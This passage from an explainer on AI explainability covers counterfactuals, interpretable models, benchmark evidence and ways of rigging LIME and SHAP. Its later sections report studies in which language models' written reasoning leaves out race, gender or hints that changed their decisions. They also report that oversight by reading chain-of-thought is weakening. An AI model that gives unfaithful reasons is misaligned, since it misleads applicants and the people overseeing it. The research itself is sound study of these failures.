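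### Counterfactuals: the nearest case with another outcome

LIME and SHAP divide a score among the inputs, whereas a counterfactual explanation gives a change to the inputs that would have altered the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted her with £45,000. She can use this explanation without learning anything about the model's internal workings, because it describes how the decision depended on facts about her life.

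Finding such a statement is like training in reverse: the weights stay fixed, and the case changes until the output matches the desired one. With *x* for the real case, *x′* for the altered one and *y′* for the desired score, the computer minimises

λ (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the second penalises moving far from the real case. Raising λ in steps forces the output closer to the target. Searching from several random starting points can produce different counterfactuals, which is useful if the nearest one involves something the person cannot change.

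What counts as "nearest" depends on how the distance *d* weighs changes in different units, such as £1,000 of income and a year of age. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far people's values typically lie from the median, and add up the results. This kind of sum tends to favour large changes to a few features over small changes to many, which keeps the explanation short.

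The researchers tried several ways of measuring the distance between a student's real data and a changed version. They used a network with 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. The search looked for changes that would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. With a plain squared distance, it proposed an earlier grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another, both impossible. With the scaled distance, it left earlier grades alone and changed the exam score. For the two Black students among the five examples, it also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged would not prove that a prediction is independent of race, because it describes only one of the ways the decision depends on the facts.

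A counterfactual can describe a model correctly and still be bad advice. The invented lender's applicant would have passed with either few recent applications or a low income, so telling her to earn less would be accurate but unhelpful. Wachter and colleagues also deliberately let each feature change on its own, without modelling how one affects another. For a network that predicted diabetes, one of their counterfactuals stated that a woman would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. That describes the model's calculation, but a treatment that changed her insulin might change her other measurements too. With photographs, the search can find changes that are too small for people to notice but still flip the model's answer, so Wachter and colleagues did not consider counterfactuals reliable for images.

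### Models that people can read from the start

With an interpretable model, the calculation is itself the explanation. One such model is a points table, which people have drawn up by hand for about a century and a computer can also derive from data. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) includes a five-line table that estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. Four lines, such as being 18 to 24 at release, each add a point, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%. To produce such a table, a program searches for whole-number points that fit past cases well, with a penalty for every line it adds.

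Readers can follow a short rule list or decision tree by answering a few yes-or-no questions. Another of Rudin's examples predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The program that found this list minimised the share of past cases the list got wrong plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, the program keeps an extra rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Older programs added rules one at a time and could end up with 200 when five would have worked as well.

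Additive models, such as the newer pneumonia model that exposed the asthma pattern, allow more detail. They have a separate graph for each feature, and often graphs for a few pairs of features, and they add up the values from these graphs. The best-known version is Microsoft's Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes as giving exact explanations of individual predictions. Every value that goes into a person's score can be read from the graphs, so no second method has to estimate it. Single-feature graphs could not reproduce the invented lender's table, because the effect of income depends on applications, but one graph of income and applications together would reproduce it exactly.

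Explanations in a readable form can still be too complex for people to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no user can understand a linear model with hundreds or thousands of important features, even if every weight is visible. Rudin accepts that no single definition of interpretability fits every field, and often measures it by how few terms a model has, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

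### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin wants organisations to use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. One of her main objections is that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, nobody would need the original model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing. An explanation can also produce the same results as the model while relying on different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with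 age and criminal history.

This argument works well against explanations that try to stand in for the whole model. It is weaker against counterfactuals, because a statement that an applicant would have passed with £45,000 can be exactly true without reproducing the model. Rudin objects that the smallest useful change differs from person to person and may depend on facts the model does not have.

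She also argues that a correct explanation may leave out too much. Some methods for images highlight the area that mattered to the network. In one of her examples, the highlighted areas are almost the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". They show where the network found its evidence but not how it used that evidence.

Rudin also argues that judges have to combine a risk score with facts the model lacks, so they need to know what the score already includes. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. She also argues that complicated models make clerical errors more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts, and if clerks had a 1% chance of mistyping each one, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error.

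The case for readable models depends on Rudin's claim that they usually don't make many more mistakes than black boxes. She limits the claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and income. On records from Broward County in Florida, the three-rule list predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. She adds that readable models can improve accuracy over time, because people who understand the results notice faults in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, switching algorithms on the same data changed performance by at most 1%, while correcting the data improved it much more.

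The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Rudin herself notes that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning and that people could probably understand it if its owner published it. It is a black box because it is secret, so a rule list that performs equally well does not show that simple models can match complex ones. The FICO result is more relevant, but it comes from a single dataset.

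Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. When the set of past cases is limited, many different models usually do almost equally well, and the larger and more varied this group is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, and even where a simple model exists, finding it can take heavy computation and expert knowledge. Rudin responds that analysts' time is worth spending to avoid a flawed model when someone's liberty or health depends on it.

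She suggests two possible rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

### How much accuracy do readable models lose?

Recent comparisons on tables of data mostly support Rudin, though they do not find readable and black-box models exactly equal. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found "no strict trade-off". *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) used 40 datasets and, like the pneumonia project, counted how often a model put a pair of cases in the right order. EBM averaged 91.9%, while LightGBM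 and XGBoost, two popular black boxes that each add up many decision trees, averaged 91.7%. Two readable models more compact than EBM trailed these three by 0.6 to 1.4 points. But EBM's small lead came from the 16 artificial datasets, and the averages imply that LightGBM was about a tenth of a point ahead on the 24 real ones.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer gap in a harder test. It selected the 51 of 1,053 datasets that best represented real prediction tasks, tuned every method extensively, and combined several tuned versions of each. Under these conditions, the best neural network would be expected to beat EBM on about five datasets in six, and LightGBM would be expected to beat EBM on about four in five. With default settings, EBM and LightGBM were almost level. Studies that tune less can therefore miss differences that appear with extensive tuning.

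On average, the best method on each dataset made 14.4% less error than EBM and 8.3% less than LightGBM, which suggests that LightGBM made only about 7% less error than EBM. For example, if EBM ranked 90% of pairs correctly, LightGBM would rank about 90.7% correctly. Plain linear models did much worse, and the best method made 30.6% less error than they did. These results suggest that replacing a black box with a good additive model reduces accuracy a little, while replacing it with a plain linear model can reduce it a lot.

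How much accuracy very short models lose depends on the task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBM was clearly better than linear models at predicting quantities, but only slightly better at predicting yes-or-no outcomes. On yes-or-no outcomes, the results of most other methods overlapped too much to give a stable ranking. A program that searches for the best possible small decision tree produced much smaller trees than the usual method with similar accuracy, though it took longer to train.

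This evidence may not apply to large lenders. Erickson and colleagues excluded datasets with more than 250,000 training cases, while Upstart trained on 104 million repayment events. Nubank's network takes long sequences of transactions as input instead of a prepared table, so its data are more like text than like SCHUFA's twelve criteria.

Rudin's premise has much less support for images and text. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) considers deep neural networks generally the best models where data are plentiful, and additive models competitive mainly on tabular data. Rudin acknowledges the large gains from deep learning on images, but offers as a counterexample a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It identifies a sparrow, for example, because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows it was trained on. She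 reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. The network actually uses these comparisons to reach its decision, which is an improvement on highlighting an area of the image afterwards. But it still relies on an ordinary deep network to calculate how similar two parts are, in a way that people can't interpret.

Rudin's stricter rule would depend heavily on what counts as equal performance. If a difference of half a point counts as unequal, a company with a large tuning budget could often keep its black box. The milder rule avoids this problem because a regulator would learn how much accuracy the black box adds, and the rule would leave open whether that gain is worth the opacity.

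### The defence of post-hoc methods

The simplest argument for explaining black boxes, rather than replacing them with readable models, is that they are already in use. A readable model that someone might build next year doesn't help a patient or borrower who has just been turned down, and an outside auditor usually has no power to replace the system. Ribeiro and colleagues add that an explanation method that works on any model lets engineers compare very different models in the same way before choosing one.

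Post-hoc methods can also expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell whether messages in online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on messages held back from training. LIME showed that the program relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The accuracy test missed the problem because the held-back messages had the same headers. An imperfect explanation can be enough for this purpose, because the engineer only needs a clue to check. Rudin grants that even an explained black box would have revealed a similar fault in a network that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on X-rays, a sign of the equipment rather than the illness.

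Wachter and colleagues argue that an explanation can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time without revealing the model's internal logic. For example, a loan applicant who reads that a higher income would have changed the outcome can check whether the lender recorded her income correctly, and the lender doesn't have to disclose its trade secrets.

Mittelstadt and colleagues compare local approximations to Newton's physics, which fails at very high speeds and very small scales. Engineers still use it safely every day because they know where it fails. Similarly, a LIME explanation could be useful to a specialist who knows how far from the original case it holds, but it can mislead a layperson who doesn't know this.

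*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers state the limits of their explanations. In its example, a bank advises a 32-year-old to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save for two years, and assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being 34 will not matter. The bank's counterfactual explanation can be correct even if both assumptions are wrong, because a complicated model might approve her at $14,000 but reject her at $15,000 or after her next birthday. The problem is general, since Günther and colleagues proved in 2025 that common post-hoc explanations can reveal nothing useful about a sufficiently complex model unless the provider adds information about these limits.

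Their sample card, based on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account with 100 marks. It says that saving more would also be fine, that her housing makes no difference, and that the advice holds only if she does not open a checking account. It also says that changing jobs might alter the result. She could use these limits to plan, but they come from a decision tree, whose branches already show where each answer holds. A bank with a large neural network would need another way to establish those limits before it could give her the same assurances.

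## Whether an explanation is true of the decision

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what influenced the decision. The letter that blamed the SCHUFA applicant's employment was unfaithful, because employment plays no part in SCHUFA's score. But a faithful explanation can still be useless. In their 2025 paper, Günther and colleagues imagine one that only repeats the model's output, as if a lender told a woman who already knew her score that the model gave her 20 points because it gave her 20 points. She would learn nothing from this, even though it concerns the right model and the right person, is not made up, and satisfies many of the criteria that researchers have proposed for good explanations.

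A useful explanation must therefore also be informative, meaning it rules out some ways the model could behave that the decision alone leaves open. Whether the common methods do this depends on how complicated the model might be.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues define this precisely by starting with every model the lender might be using, given what the applicant already knows. They first remove the models that would not have given her the score she got, then those that would not have produced the explanation she received. If the second step removes nothing, as when the explanation only repeats the score, the explanation is trivial. If it removes a few models, the explanation may still be useless, because the remaining models might treat other applicants in just as many different ways as before.

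An explanation can rule out a great deal when the model is simple. The invented lender's refused applicant had a high income and many recent credit applications, and she scored 20 when she needed 35. Suppose she knows there are only four groups of applicants, all the same size, but not how the other three score. SHAP then assigns a contribution of 0 to her income and −30 to her applications.

Few tables of scores fit those numbers. If people with a low income and many applications get *d* points, those with a high income and few applications must get 60 + *d*, and those with a low income and few applications 120 − 2*d*. No score exceeds 100, so *d* is between 10 and 40. She can now be sure that with few applications she would have scored at least 70 and got the loan. She still can't tell whether a low income would have helped her, because *d* could be above or below 35.

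With thousands of features, nobody can list the models that remain. Günther and colleagues instead measure how flexible the remaining set is, using a quantity from learning theory called Rademacher complexity. Pick *n* cases at random and toss a coin for each, labelling it +1 or −1. Then search the set for the function whose outputs best match these meaningless labels, and average the result over many repetitions:

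R = average of [ the largest value, over all *f* in the set, of (1/*n*) Σ σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ) ]

Here *x*ᵢ is a case and σᵢ is its coin toss. If outputs run from −1 to 1, R is 1 for a set of functions that can match any labels and 0 for a set with a single function, because its lucky and unlucky matches cancel out. An explanation is informative if R is strictly lower for the models that fit both the score and the explanation than for all the models that fit the score.

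### Where the common methods fail

By this measure, the applicant learns nothing useful from several popular methods unless she knows that the model is fairly simple. One kind of explanation in the table, the anchor, is a rule such as "applicants with more than three recent applications are refused", together with the share of matching cases for which it holds.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model might be | Informative if |
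|---|---|---|
| Slope of the score at the applicant's exact position, which LIME approximates | any smooth function | the slope is limited and changes only gradually |
| SHAP shares | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with some exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor without exceptions | (no such case found) | it covers more than a negligible share of people |
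| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | any smooth function, or a tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited, or the score changes only gradually and the lender reveals the new score |
| Counterfactual that is certain to be the nearest | (no such case found) | always, for the kinds of model studied |

The proof for smooth functions starts with any smooth function that matches the random labels. That function can be bent within a tiny region around the applicant until its slope there agrees with the explanation, without changing it anywhere else. It still fits the labels as well as before, so knowing the slope does not narrow down what the model could do. The same problem affects functions that look simple from a distance. If a model is a straight line with tiny, steep wiggles, the slope at one point describes a wiggle and gives no information about the line's overall slope.

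SHAP averages over many cases, but apart from the overall average, it uses the model's outputs only for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can give those cases whatever scores the SHAP shares require and treat everyone else in any way. SHAP can fail even for additive models, where it recovers each feature's contribution exactly. If the graph for income can be arbitrarily jagged, knowing the contribution at €41,237 does not help predict the contribution at €41,238. These proofs assume features that vary continuously, so that two people almost never share an exact value. Many entries in a credit file are yes-or-no facts that millions of people share, so the proofs do not directly apply to them.

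Anchors and counterfactuals, the two kinds of explanation that succeed even with complex models, both describe a region of possible cases. If an anchor's rule has no exceptions, everyone who fits it gets the same decision. If a counterfactual is the nearest case with a different outcome, everyone closer to the applicant than that case gets the same decision she did. In practice, the software searches for a nearby counterfactual but doesn't guarantee that it has found the nearest.

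Günther and colleagues assume an honest provider with unlimited computing power, so better software would not remove the problem. More explanations would not help either, because a hundred uninformative ones are still uninformative together. But the theorems show only whether an explanation carries information, not how much, and they depend on what the applicant knows. A real lender's network is one particular function, perhaps a fairly smooth one, and researchers have built accurate image classifiers whose outputs change only gradually as the input changes. The theorems therefore show that a Nubank customer could not safely draw conclusions about other cases from an explanation of the bank's network unless the bank also told her something about the network, but they do not show that the explanation would be empty.

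Günther and colleagues argue that these methods work by running the model on other cases. This is their answer to a possible defence of the methods, that an explanation should account for one decision and need not show how the model treats anyone else. Their answer seems right for most purposes, since saying that income mattered means saying something about what would have happened with a different income. It is less convincing for counterfactuals. If a lender tells an applicant that it would approve a person with certain data, and she can match those data exactly, she has learned about only one other case, but that is all she needs to know to get approved.

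### Two years later

A person who acts on a counterfactual explanation will seldom match its conditions exactly. In the 2026 paper by Günther and colleagues, a bank customer plans to reach a balance of $14,000 in two years by raising her yearly income from $50,000 to $55,000. The counterfactual assumed her present age and income, and both will have changed by then. The bank can therefore refuse her even though its explanation was true when she received it.

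She might also tell a friend with a similar age, salary and balance to save the same amount. That assumes the change works for people like her, which the counterfactual doesn't show either.

The 2026 paper proves that a counterfactual becomes informative if the provider adds either of two guarantees. One is a range of values around the recommended ones within which the approval still holds. The other is a range around her current data within which everyone is refused now but would be approved after making the same change. A promise that saving more never hurts is not enough alone, because it covers only people who match her in every other respect.

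Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards that put such guarantees into plain language. Their sample loan card also states that the same refusal and advice apply to similar applicants younger than 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 marks saved. If a guarantee holds only within a tiny range, the card shows this, so the applicant knows not to base a two-year plan on it.

SHAP needs a more elaborate card because its numbers are easier to misread. In the paper's example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, SHAP gives age a share of −0.22, and a graph of many patients' shares rises with age and reaches zero at around 53. The graph does not reliably show that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older, though the doctor might conclude that it does. When Günther and colleagues increased only the age of one patient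 whose neighbours' shares also rose with age, the predicted risk fell. The change in age had also changed the shares of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the graph for age did not show those changes.

The card therefore adds a direct test of the graph. The provider takes the 50 patients most similar to the doctor's patient, varies each one's age in the model, and draws two lines marking the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the lines are close together, the graph roughly shows how the model uses age for patients like this one. If they are far apart, the doctor should not use the graph for that purpose.

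These cards address a gap, and a provider could generate them automatically from templates. But Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether people who read them make fewer mistakes. The provider also writes the card, so an applicant who cannot inspect the model has to trust the provider's guarantees, just as she had to trust the original explanation.

### Choosing and faking explanations

Explanation methods can give conflicting accounts of one decision even when each account is consistent with the model. For the invented lender's refusal, SHAP gives income no share, LIME adds or subtracts 20 points for it depending on the settings, and a counterfactual might show that a lower income would have led to approval. All of these agree with the lender's table, but an applicant who received only one would form a belief about income that depended on which one it was. Studies from 2022 that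 Günther and colleagues cite found that methods often disagree widely on realistic models too. A lender that has to send an explanation could run several methods and send the explanation least likely to provoke a complaint.

A dishonest lender can go further and design a model to produce misleading explanations, as Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real person. The lender can therefore build a model that discriminates against real applicants but not in the artificial cases, which determine much of the explanation.

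In an invented town, half of all applicants live in the east and half in the west. Everyone in the east has a prepaid phone, and everyone in the west has a phone contract. A lender's model gives easterners 20 points and westerners 80. With its usual settings, SHAP also runs the model on easterners with contracts and westerners with prepaid phones. No such people exist, so the lender can change their scores without changing any real person's. If the model gives the imaginary easterners 80 points and the imaginary westerners 20, SHAP attributes a real easterner's whole 30-point shortfall from the average to the phone. If the lender swaps those two scores, SHAP attributes the whole shortfall to the district.

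Reading the explanation will not reveal the trick, because the explanation is still a correct calculation about the model. An auditor who could run the model on real applicants would see at once that easterners do worse, but could not tell from that result whether their phones or their addresses were the cause.

### Models that write out their own reasons

Language models, which generate text after training on large amounts of it, can state reasons for their own decisions. Many write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This provides an explanation without a separate method for reconstructing what the model did, but the chain of thought is itself an output. The network calculates with numbers that never appear in the text, and something can influence the answer without being mentioned.

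Hiring decisions are a good test because researchers can change the name on a resume without changing the qualifications. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to invite candidates to an interview and told them not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models treated Black and White candidates almost equally. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the employer's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the details were about Meta, three leading commercial models that answered only "yes" or "no" favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points.

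Asking the models to reason first removed this gap, but instructing them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

The researchers then looked for mentions of race and gender in the models' reasoning. For three models with significant gaps, keyword searches and a review by another language model found none. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Again they found no mentions in its reasoning on the 63 resumes where the decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. A recruiter who read those explanations would have seen plausible comments about qualifications and had no reason to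 suspect that race or gender had affected the decision.

Evidence from inside four open models, whose weights anyone can download, supports the view that such models act on demographic information. Using a separate set of invented scenarios, Karvonen and Marks averaged each model's internal numbers for Black people and for White people, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They did the same for men and women. They then shifted the internal numbers to the midpoint along each direction while the model assessed real resumes, and the gaps between groups fell below 2.5 points, usually below 1.

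The correction also worked when the resumes contained no names and hinted at race only through a college, such as historically Black Howard University or mostly White Georgetown. The corrected models scored between 0.1 and 3.7 points lower on a general knowledge test. The researchers corrected open models but examined the reasoning of commercial ones, so the two findings describe different systems. Still, the open models' internal numbers held information that affected their decisions.

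### What changes the answer without appearing in the reasons

Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to test for race and gender bias. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for biases and extended it beyond hiring. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on 1,336 resumes, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

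One language model reads 30 of the inputs for a task and suggests attributes that might affect a decision. Another writes two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite. The model under test decides on both and writes its reasoning. Another model checks whether the reasoning cites the attribute as a factor.

Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test to check whether an attribute affects a model's decisions. The test ignores pairs of applications that get the same decision and checks whether one version succeeds more often in the rest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs get different decisions. If the attribute had no effect, each version would succeed in about 50 of those. A split at least as uneven as 70 to 30 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. If the version with the attribute succeeded in 70, the effect would be 4 percentage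 points, because 40 more of the 1,000 applications would succeed with the attribute than without it. Since the software tests dozens of attributes for each model, it requires stronger evidence for each one than a single test would need.

An attribute that passes this test counts as an unmentioned bias if the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any attribute that systematically shifts decisions, whether or not the shift is unfair, and leave users to judge whether an attribute is a legitimate reason.

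They found 52 such effects, ranging from 1.5 to 6 points and averaging 3.4. Some come from different tests of the same thing. For example, six versions test gender in hiring by changing pronouns, first names or other wording.

Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial effect favoured minority applicants. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women, and five favoured candidates whose names or affiliations suggested they were Black. The search also found attributes that earlier work had not tested. QwQ-32B favoured candidates who spoke Spanish by 4 points, though the job description mentioned no language. Two Google models had loan approval rates 3.3 and 4.4 points higher when the applicant wrote formally.

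In one synthetic loan application, a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564 wanted to buy a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income exceptionally high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and refused the loan. When it described him as African American, the model called the income strong and approved the loan. Someone who read only one of these explanations would probably have accepted it.

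A single pair is weak evidence, because the researchers used a setting that makes answers vary at random even when the input stays the same, but the overall pattern for this attribute is far stronger. The effect was 6 points over 1,490 pairs, and its reported significance implies that roughly 150 decisions changed, about 120 of them in favour of the African American version. If ethnicity caused only the net 90 changes in that version's favour, candid reasoning would have cited it in about 60% of the changed pairs, but the actual reasoning cited it in 1.7%.

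The 30% limit is harder to defend for weaker effects. If 500 of 2,500 decisions changed, mostly at random, and an attribute caused 75 of those changes, a model that cited the attribute every time it mattered would cite it in only 15% of the changed pairs and would still count as having an unmentioned bias. The low citation rates in the examples that Arcuschin and colleagues describe in detail, from 1.7% to 12.4%, suggest that real omissions are common, but the count of 52 may include some attributes that the models cited whenever they affected the decision.

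The size of the effects is also somewhat uncertain. Only 35 of the 52 have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, though the intervals are wider than necessary because they treat the two versions of each application as unrelated samples. The method did fairly well in tests where the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour an attribute and hide the bias, catching 85% of these cases. However, a rewritten application may still differ in more than the intended attribute, and the hiring task covered only software engineering.

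Grok 4.1 Fast behaved differently from the other models. Its reasoning cited one attribute related to race in 67.5% of ordinary applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In university admissions, the method found no unmentioned biases in Grok. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that this does not make Grok less biased, because the method sets aside any influence that the reasoning cites often enough. The method also counts a denial as a citation. In loan decisions, Grok's reasoning often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. If the background affected the decision anyway, that reasoning would be false rather than merely incomplete, and the method would not report it.

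### How much partial reasons help

An incomplete account can still help someone looking for faults. If a model's reasoning cites an applicant's neighbourhood, an auditor has a lead, much as the word "Posting" exposed the faulty message classifier, but the auditor learns very little if the reasoning doesn't mention it. On similar grounds, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring written reasoning as one check alongside others in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, while accepting that it will miss some misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors generally caught more misbehaviour when they read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions.

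Checking whether an explanation omits something the model used is also a strict test of faithfulness. In April 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. As Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

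There is some evidence that the written steps do affect the answers, though they can leave out other influences. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions designed to reveal stereotypes. Bias in the reasoning was only loosely related to bias in the answers, with correlations below 0.6 in most cases. But when the researchers inserted unbiased reasoning into the prompt, all five models gave less biased answers.

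That is little comfort to a person who has been refused. An auditor can treat the stated reasons as clues and test them, but an applicant is likely to act on them. The janitor who read that his income looked suspicious might send in his payslips, which would not help because the decision depended on his ethnicity.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, where a model needs the intermediate steps to reach an answer. Screening a resume is easier, so a model can decide without those steps and still write something plausible. If they are right, written reasoning is least dependable for the routine decisions that organisations most want to automate.

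This safeguard is weakening even on hard problems. OpenAI researchers compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer ones more often solve difficult tasks without writing out the steps, according to the Russian business publication Инк. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make such systems possible to monitor are weakening. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some have weakened faster than they expected.

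Seeing more of a model's reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. In a simulated security test described by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of rule-breaking by the related model GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. The offending model's reasons may have been persuasive enough to make violations look acceptable. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the difference, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

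## Whether people understand the explanations they are given

Even a faithful and informative explanation can leave its reader with a false idea of the model. At the invented lender, SHAP gave the refused applicant's high income a share of 0 and her many recent credit applications a share of −30. A loan officer reading these figures may conclude that income doesn't matter, and feel that he now understands the refusal. If he is then asked to predict the score of an applicant with a low income and just as many recent applications, he will say 20, but the model would give 40, which is enough for a loan.

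Studies of explanations measure at least four things: whether people feel that they understand the model, whether they can predict its output, whether they catch its errors, and whether they make better decisions with its help. The officer would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. A colleague who had memorised the lender's four scores could predict all of them, but might not notice that the model was wrong about a well-paid applicant who had made many applications only because she was comparing mortgage offers. A third officer might ignore all explanations, follow the model every time and make better loans than the other two, because the model assesses borrowers more accurately than they do.

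The most direct evidence that people understand an explanation, meaning that they can use it correctly, is that they can predict the model's behavior or catch its errors. But researchers have no agreed way to measure understanding. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 user studies, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) describe questionnaires, interviews, and tests of speed and accuracy. Results can differ depending on the measure used. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a comparison in which how explainable people found a system correlated strongly with their trust in it but only modestly with their accuracy. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites another comparison, of three methods that highlight parts of images, in which the best method depended on whether it was judged by people's ratings, their test results or automatic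 measures. Reinhard (2026) reviewed 107 experiments and concluded that it is still unclear how explanations affect people's perceptions and how those perceptions affect real outcomes.

Some newer experiments deliberately keep the measures separate. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) uses a model trained on incomplete data so that it performs badly in known ranges of certain features. Participants answer multiple-choice questions about how the model works and, in a separate task, have to find those ranges.

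### The illusion of understanding

The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people felt they knew how bicycles and zips worked until they had to explain them in detail. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study in which Chromik and colleagues found a similar effect with AI. Participants read seemingly clear explanations of a model and felt that they understood it, but then did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

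Adding text to an explanation can strengthen people's feeling that they understand it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts that explained a model's output, with and without accompanying text from a language model. The text raised their ratings of understanding and trust, including among the 75 people whose attention the researchers had verified. The text may have helped them read the charts, but ratings alone can't show that.

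Specialists are prone to the illusion too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, along with charts from either SHAP or a readable additive model. The study tested whether the charts would help participants notice six common problems, several of which the researchers had planted in the data. For example, they had changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four participants questioned the jump. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

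Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Each chart had an axis showing a score. Depending on the chart, between 1.9% and 5.6% of respondents accurately described what the score meant, and about half did not understand it at all. This is a strict test, since a person can see which feature has the longest bar without knowing what the bar measures. People who felt more confident about the charts also tended to read them more accurately.

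Some respondents saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but few voiced suspicion, and they were about as willing to deploy it as people who saw the real charts. The 2020 study had no comparison group without charts, so it does not show that the charts made anyone worse at finding faults. Kaur (2024) later cited several studies in which practitioners and lay users misused or over-trusted such tools.

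*Explanation Navigator* (2026) attributes misunderstandings to what an explanation omits as well as to how people reason about it. SHAP's output does not show that a share of 0 can be the average of a gain and a loss, so the loan officer made the most natural guess about what the 0 meant.

### Predicting a model but missing its mistakes

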